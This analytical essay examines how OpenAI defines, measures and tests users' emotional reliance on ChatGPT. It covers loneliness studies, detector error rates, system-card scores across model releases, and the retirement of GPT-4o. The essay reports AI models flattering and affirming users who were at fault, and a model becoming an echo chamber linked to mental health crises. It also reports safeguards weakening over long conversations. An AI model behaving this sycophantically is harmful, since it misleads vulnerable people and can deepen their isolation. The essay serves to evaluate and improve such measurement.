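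*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months to test whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. People whose use of social chatbots rose went on to become lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only for the reverse, with people who felt less connected going on to use chatbots more. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. But the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness rests on one survey question, and the researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots in this study either.

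OpenAI cannot infer from heavy use that people are doing well, whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it. If heavy use makes people lonelier, counting it as success rewards harm. If loneliness leads to heavy use, the heaviest users still include many people who are doing badly, and a rise in their use may mean that their lives are getting worse.

### Experiments that change how the model behaves

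Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by giving people different models. Cheng and colleagues did this to test affirmation, both in live conversations about real conflicts and in a more tightly controlled experiment. In the experiment, 804 people imagined being the person whom members of an online forum had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the forum. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller in the live conversations (25% and 10%), probably because people know more about their own quarrels than they can learn from an AI's reply.

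Participants in both experiments rated the affirming model's replies about 9% higher in quality. The effects held after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they weren't limited to unusually gullible people.

This undermines the assumption that people can accurately judge how much they benefit. Someone who returns to an affirming model may have thought it over and concluded that the advice was good. OpenAI would then learn from the visit what the person believes about ChatGPT, a belief that ChatGPT helped to form. The experiments measured only intentions, so it is unknown how often this leads people to return.

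Cheng and colleagues also found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain why affirmation made people less willing to make amends. If so, a model could reduce this effect without contradicting the user, for instance by asking the student how his flatmate saw the evening.

The problem was common among 11 models tested in 2025. On average, their responses described the user as not at fault in 51% of forum disputes in which human readers had decided that the user was at fault.

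The UK AI Security Institute's trials of relationship-seeking AI vary a different trait, how much a model behaves like a companion. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a network's internal activity as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold, formal and relationship-avoiding to warm, social and relationship-seeking, with the unaltered model in the middle. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the versions came across as increasingly relationship-seeking in even steps and that all of them remained coherent.

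Kirk and colleagues compare five evenly spaced levels of warmth, so they can see whether an effect grows steadily or appears only at the extreme, which OpenAI's comparison of two voices can't show. A company needs to know this when it decides how warm to make a chatbot. They also follow people over repeated conversations, so they can separate the effect of a warmer model from the effect of more contact with it. And because they measured relationship-seeking in 100 existing models with the same test prompts, they can place those models on the same scale.

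### Evidence of benefits

Chatbots can help people who are struggling. Heinz and colleagues spent several years building Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and gave 106 of them access (Psychiatric News, 2025). The researchers prompted these people to use Therabot daily for four weeks, then left it available without prompting for another four. The results were promising, and trials of other counselling chatbots have often found modest reductions in distress too.

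The Therabot trial included a comparison group without access to the chatbot, so it is stronger evidence of benefit than the average fall in loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. But Therabot's makers set out to reduce particular symptoms, trained it on material that a psychiatrist and a psychologist had helped to write, and judged it by whether those symptoms eased. ChatGPT is a general product, and OpenAI trains it partly on what users like. The Therabot trial therefore shows that a chatbot can help people when its makers aim for that and test whether it does, but not that conversations with ChatGPT have the same effect.

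Replika is a closer comparison in one respect, because people use it for company and its makers market it as a friend who always listens. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that it can relieve loneliness. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the year-long study, since a conversation can help someone feel less lonely that night without giving them more friends over the following year.

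The trial of ChatGPT may also have understated its benefits. OpenAI and MIT looked for negative effects of emotional use, and their questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. None of these four scores would directly measure whether ChatGPT helped a participant understand her lab results or spend two fewer hours a week on paperwork. A fair measure of whether ChatGPT leaves people better off would have to include such benefits.

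### How OpenAI could measure wellbeing

The simplest method is to survey the users in an A/B test about their lives every few months. Choosing between versions A and B wouldn't take many answers. With 200 from each group, a gap of 70% to 55% would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Bias in which users respond is a bigger problem than a small number of responses. Suppose people who are better off are twice as likely to respond as everyone else. B's true figure of 55% would then appear as 71%, and OpenAI might announce that seven in ten users were better off. A's true figure of 70% would appear as 82%, so A would still come out ahead. A comparison can therefore show which version is better even when the figure for each is wrong, as long as the bias is similar in both groups.

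Surveys will always produce far less data than usage logs, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn when the logs are trustworthy. A company can rely more on use if changes that increase it also tend to increase reported benefit, and should rely on it less if those changes tend to reduce reported benefit. OpenAI could also ask people after a session how much they got out of it. In the model, very long sessions are associated with more benefit if considered interest tends to outlast impulse (*q* greater than *p*), and with less if impulse tends to outlast interest.

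It also helps to ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the moreish example in the first table, the user wants two items but consumes three, and the difference reveals the moreishness that the platform can't observe directly. But minimising regretted time would be a poor goal in itself, because regretted time would also be zero if nobody used ChatGPT.

Break reminders can provide the same kind of information. A reminder gives users a chance to consider whether they want to continue, so it should have little effect on those who do and a large effect on those who are staying only on impulse. If a comparison group showed that reminders caused many of the exits OpenAI reported among teenagers, that would mean the reminders work, but it would also suggest that ChatGPT had been keeping many of those teenagers longer than they wanted.

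Randomized withdrawal measures the total effect more directly. Researchers persuade a random half of a group of volunteers to stop using a product, then compare them with the other half. Kleinberg and colleagues cite such trials with social media, in which people who stopped were no less happy and some were happier. OpenAI could pay a random half of its volunteers to stop using ChatGPT for a month and pay the other half to do so later. It would need to make sure that those who stopped didn't switch to another chatbot, such as Claude. People who missed ChatGPT's help with studying or tax forms would presumably report that too, so the result would count benefits as well as harms.

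Taking ChatGPT away from people can't show which part of it affects their wellbeing. Participants in the 2025 trial chose how much to use it, so OpenAI could test the effect of the amount of use by assigning volunteers different daily limits. It could also test a single feature, such as the question at the end of a reply, by removing only that feature.

Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to any experiment concerning their emotional wellbeing. This is a good principle, but it is hard to apply to ordinary A/B testing, because a new personality may affect people's wellbeing whether or not anyone measures it. If OpenAI needs consent only when it surveys wellbeing, it faces fewer restrictions when it tests a warmer model and measures only clicks. OpenAI could instead ask a large panel of users once for permission to test different versions on them and survey them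 over the following year.

People may change their minds about advice once they know how it turned out, as the shoppers did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, so OpenAI could also ask consenting users about a particular conversation three months later. For the student who quarrelled with his flatmate, "Are you still in touch with him?" is a better question than "Was this helpful?" His answer alone can't show that ChatGPT ended the friendship, but answers from thousands of users randomly assigned to different versions could show which version does more harm.

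OpenAI has published parts of such a programme. The trial measured the same people's loneliness and social lives over 28 days. The November 2024 survey ran only once, but repeating its questions every quarter would have produced a series. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of heightened attachment and its October 2026 figures on teenagers describe what people do in ChatGPT, but neither publication reports whether the same users' lives improved over time.

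## How OpenAI defines, trains against and tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has gone further in developing tests for emotional reliance than for any other part of user wellbeing. In October 2025, it described a five-step process for addressing emotional reliance, which it also applies to self-harm and to psychosis and mania. OpenAI defines the harm, begins to measure it, has outside clinicians review the definitions, changes the model and the product, and measures again. It also promised to add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

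### Defining unhealthy attachment

OpenAI writes its definitions into "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe a type of sensitive conversation and good and bad replies to it. It uses these guides both to train the model and to track its performance. The October post only summarises the guide to emotional reliance, which distinguishes "healthy engagement" from exclusive attachment at the expense of the rest of a person's life.

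Under this definition, strong feelings about ChatGPT don't by themselves count as emotional reliance. A woman who calls ChatGPT her best friend but sees her sister every week and does her job would probably count as healthy, but not if she stopped taking her sister's calls because she preferred talking to ChatGPT. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since it doesn't treat affection as an illness. The definition is harder to apply to a housebound man who had no friends before he started using ChatGPT, because his attachment is exclusive but he may not have lost anything by it.

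The student who quarrelled with his flatmate would probably count as a healthy user too. He went to ChatGPT for advice and never expressed any attachment to it. He lost a friend because the replies were too agreeable, which is a problem for a sycophancy test to detect rather than a test of emotional reliance.

OpenAI also has to infer emotional reliance from text. The harm from someone's attachment mostly happens outside the conversation, so OpenAI can see it only if the user mentions it. For example, someone who has stopped going to lectures and spends the day discussing novels with ChatGPT may leave no sign of a problem in the chats.

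OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers talking to AI shows how it wants ChatGPT to respond to signs of emotional reliance. The reply says that ChatGPT is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that real people can surprise and challenge the user. It then asks what makes ChatGPT easier to talk to. It also offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud". Constant availability is one reason a chatbot is easier to rely on than a friend, so the reply recommends other people while reminding the user of an advantage that people lack. Suggesting that the user call a particular person that evening might have helped more. But a brisker reply could also drive away someone who has nobody to call, so reasonable people could judge this one differently.

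By September 2026, OpenAI had a short version of the rule for users of all ages: the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. This rule covers ChatGPT's behavior, while the taxonomy also describes the user's state. OpenAI has published estimates of how many people seem attached and test scores for how well ChatGPT replies to them.

### Counting the users who seem attached

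OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in late 2025, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. They report that OpenAI's safety team got the 0.15% figure by analysing a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August, so it probably doesn't describe the spring, when GPT-4o was the default.

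If attached users sent as many messages per person as other users, they would account for 0.15% of all messages, and one in five of their messages would show attachment. If they sent five times as many, one in 25 would. In both cases, most of their messages would look ordinary, and a reviewer who read one at random would usually see nothing wrong.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It hasn't published its detector's error rates, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are attached, that the detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity), and that it correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

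| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not attached | about 1,000 | about 997,500 | 998,500 |

The detector wrongly flags one unattached user in a thousand, but only about 57% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flagged five in a thousand, there would be about 5,000 false flags, and 21% of flags would be correct.

The published figure could therefore be too high or too low. If OpenAI flagged 0.15% of users and did not correct for detection errors, the true share would be about 0.06%, or some 450,000 people, with the detector in the example. With a more cautious detector that wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 but caught only half of the attached ones, it would be about 0.28%, or 2.2 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

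Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said people prone to delusional thinking, whom some studies put at 5% to 15% of the population, are among those most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. That range doesn't conflict with OpenAI's figure, because it includes everyone who might be susceptible, while OpenAI counts only people who showed signs in one week. The weekly share also understates how many people are affected over a year, because some stay attached for only a few months.

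### What the clinicians did

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with this work. Each did one or more of several tasks, which included writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the model's replies, and advising on the general approach.

In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 507. That sample probably includes the replies from both models, because the samples for OpenAI's three topics add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies in all.

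OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind the 42% reduction. If clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's replies, they disliked 29% of GPT-5's, and if they disliked a fifth, they disliked about 12%. With some 250 replies from each model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in either case. GPT-5 very probably did improve, but the share of its replies that clinicians still disliked is unknown.

Across the three topics, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were only about 42–54% of the way from that baseline to perfect agreement. OpenAI calls this level of agreement "fair". The disagreement isn't surprising, since good therapists differ on how hard to push a lonely person towards other people. But no reply can satisfy two clinicians who disagree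 about it, so OpenAI has to choose whose judgement to write into its policy.

OpenAI says the clinicians who graded replies were independent. It doesn't say whether any of them had also written ideal replies for the project, or whether they knew which model each reply came from.

### What OpenAI changed, and how much it helped

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model further and released the new version on 3 October 2025. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI doesn't explain how it used the taxonomies in training. It may have fine-tuned the model on the clinicians' ideal replies, rewarded it for following the policy, or both.

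OpenAI then reported three results for emotional reliance, which differ in what they measure and in which older model they use for comparison.

| Where OpenAI measured | Older model | Result for the October model |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | GPT-5, 15 August version | About 80% fewer non-compliant replies |
| Difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
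| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5, 15 August version | 97% compliant, up from 50% |

The live figure is the closest to what users experience, but OpenAI gives no starting rate for it. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages, or about 300 in a million, show signs of attachment. If the August model replied badly to a fifth of those, that would be 60 bad replies per million messages, and an 80% cut would leave 12.

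The automated test shows the largest improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.507 and 0.976, which means failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. Clinicians found a drop of only 42%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than GPT-5 in this respect. All else being equal, their comparison should have shown the larger improvement.

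They may have seen different conversations. The standards also differ. The October post describes the automated result as compliance with OpenAI's "desired behavior", but according to the addendum, the grader, a language model, checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A bland reply that ignored the user's loneliness could pass that check and still disappoint a psychologist. Training may also have made the model better at satisfying the written policy than at satisfying the people whose judgement the policy is supposed to capture. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell these explanations apart. The 42% figure is the better guide to how good the replies seem to a trained human.

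The asterisk beside the 0.507 means that the test did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI ran it afterwards and found that the model failed about half the time. Later in August, OpenAI credited GPT-5 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) with "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figure.

That claim may still be true, because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each mishandle 2% of all conversations, but not the same ones. The first model would score near zero and the second near 100% on a test made up only of the first model's failures, even though both fail equally often overall. OpenAI's test was less lopsided, since the August model passed half of it, but the jump from 0.507 to 0.976 probably exaggerates the improvement for the same reason. The live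 measurement doesn't have this flaw, and an 80% drop there suggests that a good part of the improvement was real.

### The score in later releases

OpenAI kept its promise to make emotional reliance a standard test. From November 2025 to August 2026, its system cards for ChatGPT's main models included emotional reliance scores for each new model and for earlier ones. The table compares each model's score with its predecessor's score from the same card. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

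| New model | System card | Predecessor's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | August 2026 | 0.965 | 0.988 |
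| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August 2026 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 2026 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.785 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July 2026 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.985 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | July 2026 | 0.915 | 0.953 |

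Comparisons between cards are unreliable, as OpenAI warns, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test conversations. The August 2025 model scored 0.507 in October's card and 0.688 in November's. With about 1,000 conversations in each test, chance would explain a difference of a few hundredths at most, so OpenAI must have changed something between the two tests.

Six of the 13 models in the table scored lower than their predecessors, and OpenAI released all six. It released the first two within weeks of the promise. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant failed 5.5% of the difficult conversations on emotional reliance, about four times the October model's 1.4%. Early A/B tests also suggested that it did worse, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking's offline score fell slightly, but it did better than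 its predecessor with real users, a result in which OpenAI had high confidence.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on proxy measures even when A/B tests looked good. Six months later, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on the proxy measure, and the A/B tests, if anything, also pointed to a decline. OpenAI released the model, described the change as a "slight regression" and said that it was investigating. GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August model, both offline and with real users, so people were better protected than they had been three months earlier.

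The addendum doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 Instant more conversational, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* linked the model's warmer tone to its lower score. The link is plausible, since a warm reply can easily become an invitation to rely on the model, but nobody has published a test of it. Willison complained that the addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests for categories such as emotional reliance cover. Without the test conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the extra failures involved using pet names or discouraging users from seeing friends.

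A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claimed that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on emotional reliance, among other areas. That was true of GPT-5.2 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell by 0.7 points. The drop was probably noise, because GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 Instant in OpenAI's later tests.

### Simulated users

Until early 2026, OpenAI tested each model on a fixed conversation, usually a very long one in which an earlier model had already behaved badly, and graded only the final reply. For the tests in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and it graded every reply.

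OpenAI considers this a more rigorous test, and in some ways it is, because a model has to behave well throughout and problems that build up slowly have time to appear. But the model no longer starts from a conversation that has already gone wrong, and an easy reply at the start counts as much as a hard one at the end.

The score is now the share of messages that comply with policy, which can make a model look safer than it would if OpenAI counted conversations. If a conversation has 20 replies and failures are independent, a model that complies in 99.5% of its messages would break the policy at least once in about 10% of conversations, and one that complies in 96.3% would do so in about 53%. If failures cluster, fewer conversations would contain one. OpenAI doesn't publish figures by conversation.

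Those two compliance rates are the May 2026 scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of failing messages rose sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%, yet OpenAI reported that the drop in score was not statistically significant, which suggests the test was small. With 200 independent messages per model, these rates would mean one failure against about seven, which chance could explain. With 1,000 each, they would mean five against 37, which chance couldn't explain. A larger test could still give a non-significant result if its messages came from only a few conversations, because messages from the same conversation provide less independent information. If a test can't distinguish a sevenfold rise in failures from chance, it isn't much use for deciding whether to stop a release.

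OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice after releasing it. In OpenAI's August comparison, the original scored 0.965 on emotional reliance, the May update 0.988 and the June update 0.989. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was trying to raise this score, but the sequence looks like a repair after release. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol then replaced the June update and scored 0.961, just below the original's score. OpenAI called its performance on emotional reliance "largely comparable" to the June update's.

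The August card also has a separate test that applies OpenAI's stricter standards for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance, against 0.937 for the June update, and OpenAI again found the difference not significant. Sol broke the teenage standard in about one in thirteen of the test's deliberately difficult cases. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol in both the general and teenage tests.

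Scores dropped more for the reasoning models. In July 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.4 Thinking at 0.985 and GPT-5.5 at 0.915, so the newer model's share of failing messages was more than five times as high.

These results show that OpenAI doesn't require a new model to match the previous one on emotional reliance, though it could still have a fixed minimum. The 2026 cards mention a "safety bar" that a model's underlying behaviour has to meet, but give no number. If OpenAI applied a minimum to reasoning models in November 2025, it was no higher than 0.785, the score GPT-5.1 Thinking had at release. OpenAI may also have held back weaker candidates that never appeared in a card. On the public record, the test has not stopped a release, though it has led OpenAI to disclose drops, promise investigations and keep monitoring after launch.

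### Long conversations

The people most likely to rely on ChatGPT also tend to talk to it longest, and its safeguards have been weakest in long conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly direct a user who mentions suicide to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the admission followed a wrongful-death lawsuit by a teenager's parents.

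By October 2025, OpenAI had put together a set of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them. This estimate covered self-harm and suicide, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for emotional reliance in long conversations. Responding to the Stanford finding that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns over many exchanges, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made "meaningful improvements" in long conversations.

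A model also has to detect risks that spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

With this and other changes, safe replies in OpenAI's difficult tests rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm within a single long conversation. Across several conversations, they rose by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant. These are relative gains with no starting rate given, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's more recent claim that the newer models followed policy in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations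 about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 90% in the August card, so the 99% probably comes from a different model or test.

OpenAI limits the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It has said it might use similar methods next in biology and cybersecurity, but has not mentioned emotional reliance. Yet reliance is the problem a single conversation is least likely to reveal, because thirty evening chats can each look harmless while the user gradually stops seeing anyone else.

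OpenAI has good reasons to hold back. A note that someone seems lonely is more intrusive than a warning about suicide, and the summaries contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users may feel insulted if ChatGPT wrongly treats them as dependent. But ChatGPT's memory already draws on earlier conversations to make replies more personal. As OpenAI has described them, neither memory nor the summaries are used to detect when someone is relying on ChatGPT too much.

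### A broader benchmark, and tests by outsiders

OpenAI has since begun to test less dramatic conversations. According to Digital Trends, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped shape a new benchmark in 2026. It tests whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. It also covers everyday conversations about stress, relationships and difficult personal situations, where too much agreement could reinforce unhealthy assumptions. These would include a case like the student and his flatmate, which the emotional reliance test would probably miss. OpenAI reports progress on the benchmark, but it helped create the benchmark as well as the models.

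Two outside studies, one by Transluce and one by the City University of New York with King's College London, also found improvement. Transluce's is more relevant here because it tested for dependence, among other things. Digital Trends doesn't describe either study's design, including how long the conversations were, whether real people took part or who graded the replies. A study based on ten-message conversations, for instance, would provide little evidence about someone who has talked to ChatGPT every night for a year.

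The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the 2025 user studies had more mixed findings on GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lab found significant improvement in conversations that mimicked mental health crises, but that the model still faltered in responding to feelings of addiction to chatbots. They don't describe the design of this study either, or say whether the lab tested the August or the October version.

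The finding agrees with OpenAI's own retrospective score of 0.507 if the model was the August version, but would be harder to reconcile with the score of 0.976 if it was the October version. A user who writes "I think I'm addicted to you" has already stated the problem, so ChatGPT doesn't need to detect it. If a model handled such a message badly but passed nearly all of OpenAI's test, that would suggest the test leaves out some important conversations.

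### Good replies and better lives

Nearly all of these results, from OpenAI and from outsiders, measure how often a model writes something that a policy forbids or a clinician dislikes. They don't show whether emotionally attached users see their friends more after reading the replies that pass.

A good reply may not change what the user does. Someone could read the sample reply every evening, agree that they deserve connection with other people, and keep talking to ChatGPT until two in the morning. They might even stay longer if they liked its gentle concern. A model could score a perfect 1 with that person for a year, and it would get the same score if its reply persuaded them to call an old friend.

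Policy scores are still useful. OpenAI can produce them before a release, and a reply that discourages someone from seeing their family is bad regardless of its effect. OpenAI can also act on a bad reply much more easily than on a rise in loneliness, which could have many causes. But the scores measure only the model's replies, not how those replies affect people's lives, and OpenAI's fifth step, measuring again, mostly repeats the same measurement.

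The prevalence estimate comes closer to measuring an outcome, because it counts users who seem attached. If better replies reduce attachment, the share should fall faster among people who get the better model. OpenAI could test this by giving two versions to randomly chosen groups for several months. If each group had a million people and the better version reduced the number of attached users by 10%, the hypothetical detector described earlier would flag about 2,350 people in the group with the worse version and 2,210 in the other. That difference is about twice its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could use larger groups.

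The comparison would have a serious weakness, because if ChatGPT gently redirects people whenever they say they prefer it to their friends, some will learn to stop saying so. The detector would then flag fewer users even if they were just as attached as before. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to ask a sample of people in both groups how often they had seen their friends that month.

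## What happened when user wellbeing conflicted with growth

OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance measure how well its models reply to people who may be too attached to them, but not how much growth the company would give up to protect those people. Better evidence of that comes from decisions in which the safer version of ChatGPT was also likely to be less popular. OpenAI has faced several such decisions since April 2025. It has explained some of them publicly, but much of what outsiders know comes from leaks, which are often incomplete and may reflect the leaker's views.

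### Bringing GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users, although subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan kept it. Turley told Heath that OpenAI had wanted to simplify ChatGPT because most people find it overwhelming to choose between models. He did not say that GPT-4o was bad for anyone. After several days of protest, Altman announced that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could have GPT-4o back. He wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced, that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models.

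OpenAI moved hundreds of millions of people to a model that, according to the company's own tests, flattered them much less than GPT-4o, but it soon let some of them go back to GPT-4o.

Falling use doesn't seem to have forced OpenAI's decision to run the older model. Turley said that growth after the launch looked good. When Heath asked why OpenAI would then pay to run an old model, Turley answered that a great product has to serve its most devoted users as well as average ones, and that short-term decisions driven by metrics usually ruin a product. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't decide by usage metrics alone. But the users it accommodated were paying customers, some of whom had become attached to the model in a way that Turley found worrying. OpenAI let them choose it even though it scored higher on sycophancy. Most people use the free version, and OpenAI kept them on GPT-5, which limited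 the number of people affected.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The real number may have been several times higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries had put daily users in the hundreds of millions the previous spring.

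The percentage also makes demand look lower than it was. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI seems to have counted them in the total. If ChatGPT had 400 million daily users, 0.1% would be 400,000 people, or about 0.8% of the more than 50 million paying subscribers OpenAI reported in March. That is still a small share, but a model that people have to pay for and pick from a menu will usually have few users, whether or not it is good for them.

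Those users argued that GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI wanted them to use, was colder and could not replace GPT-4o. They especially objected to the safeguards OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." During a live podcast that month, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

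Users attached to GPT-4o could also argue that it helped them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent to practise social skills, or to track their thoughts as in a journal. For some of the most attached users, she said, losing GPT-4o could be like losing a friend. An adult who has used a model for a year and says it helps knows things about her own life that OpenAI doesn't. Her judgement could be wrong, especially if the model has flattered her, but OpenAI had no measurement of her wellbeing to check it against.

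OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It did not argue that GPT-4o harmed people, though it could have made a case from wellbeing. GPT-4o had scored worse on sycophancy than a newer model, and clinicians had found more undesired replies from it in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries had also found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. They wrote that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people in the spring and summer of 2025, when GPT-4o was mostly the default.

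The people who kept choosing GPT-4o for six months probably included an unusually large share of attached users. Its flaws could hurt those users most, which strengthens the case for removing the model, but also for removing it slowly. Turley had promised users a warning before any retirement, and OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice. Business and education customers got longer and could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Some individuals used OpenAI's developer service to build their own copies, which wouldn't come with ChatGPT's break reminders.

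Withdrawing GPT-4o gradually could also have shown whether losing it left people lonelier, and for how long. OpenAI could have retired the model a month later for a random half of consenting users and surveyed both groups, but it is not known to have done so.

OpenAI gave up very little growth by retiring GPT-4o, so that decision reveals little about its priorities. They are clearer from the six months between August and February, when OpenAI kept selling the model because customers wanted it, even though it did worse on OpenAI's own safety measures.

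### Warmer personalities

OpenAI also tried to give its newer models more of what people had liked in GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by mid-October 2025 Altman was saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax some restrictions. He had some grounds for this, because a 3 October update to GPT-5 had greatly reduced bad replies in OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations. Customers could soon choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" ChatGPT, and OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

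Critics worried that friendlier models would flatter people again. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy, but that the two come from different behaviours. The spokesperson said that OpenAI can train and test them separately, so it can make a model friendlier without making it more agreeable or less accurate.

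In principle this is right, since a kind reply can still tell someone that they are wrong. But it doesn't deal with attachment. A model could correct every false belief a lonely user has, in the voice of a close friend, and the user might rely on it more because it was honest. GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational and scored worse on emotional reliance, which gives some reason for concern, though nobody has shown that its warmth was the cause.

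The settings also make ChatGPT harder to evaluate. A sycophancy score for the default personality may not apply to a user who has chosen "friendly" and turned up both warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI could test the extreme combinations and publish the worst result.

### The expert council and the plan for erotica

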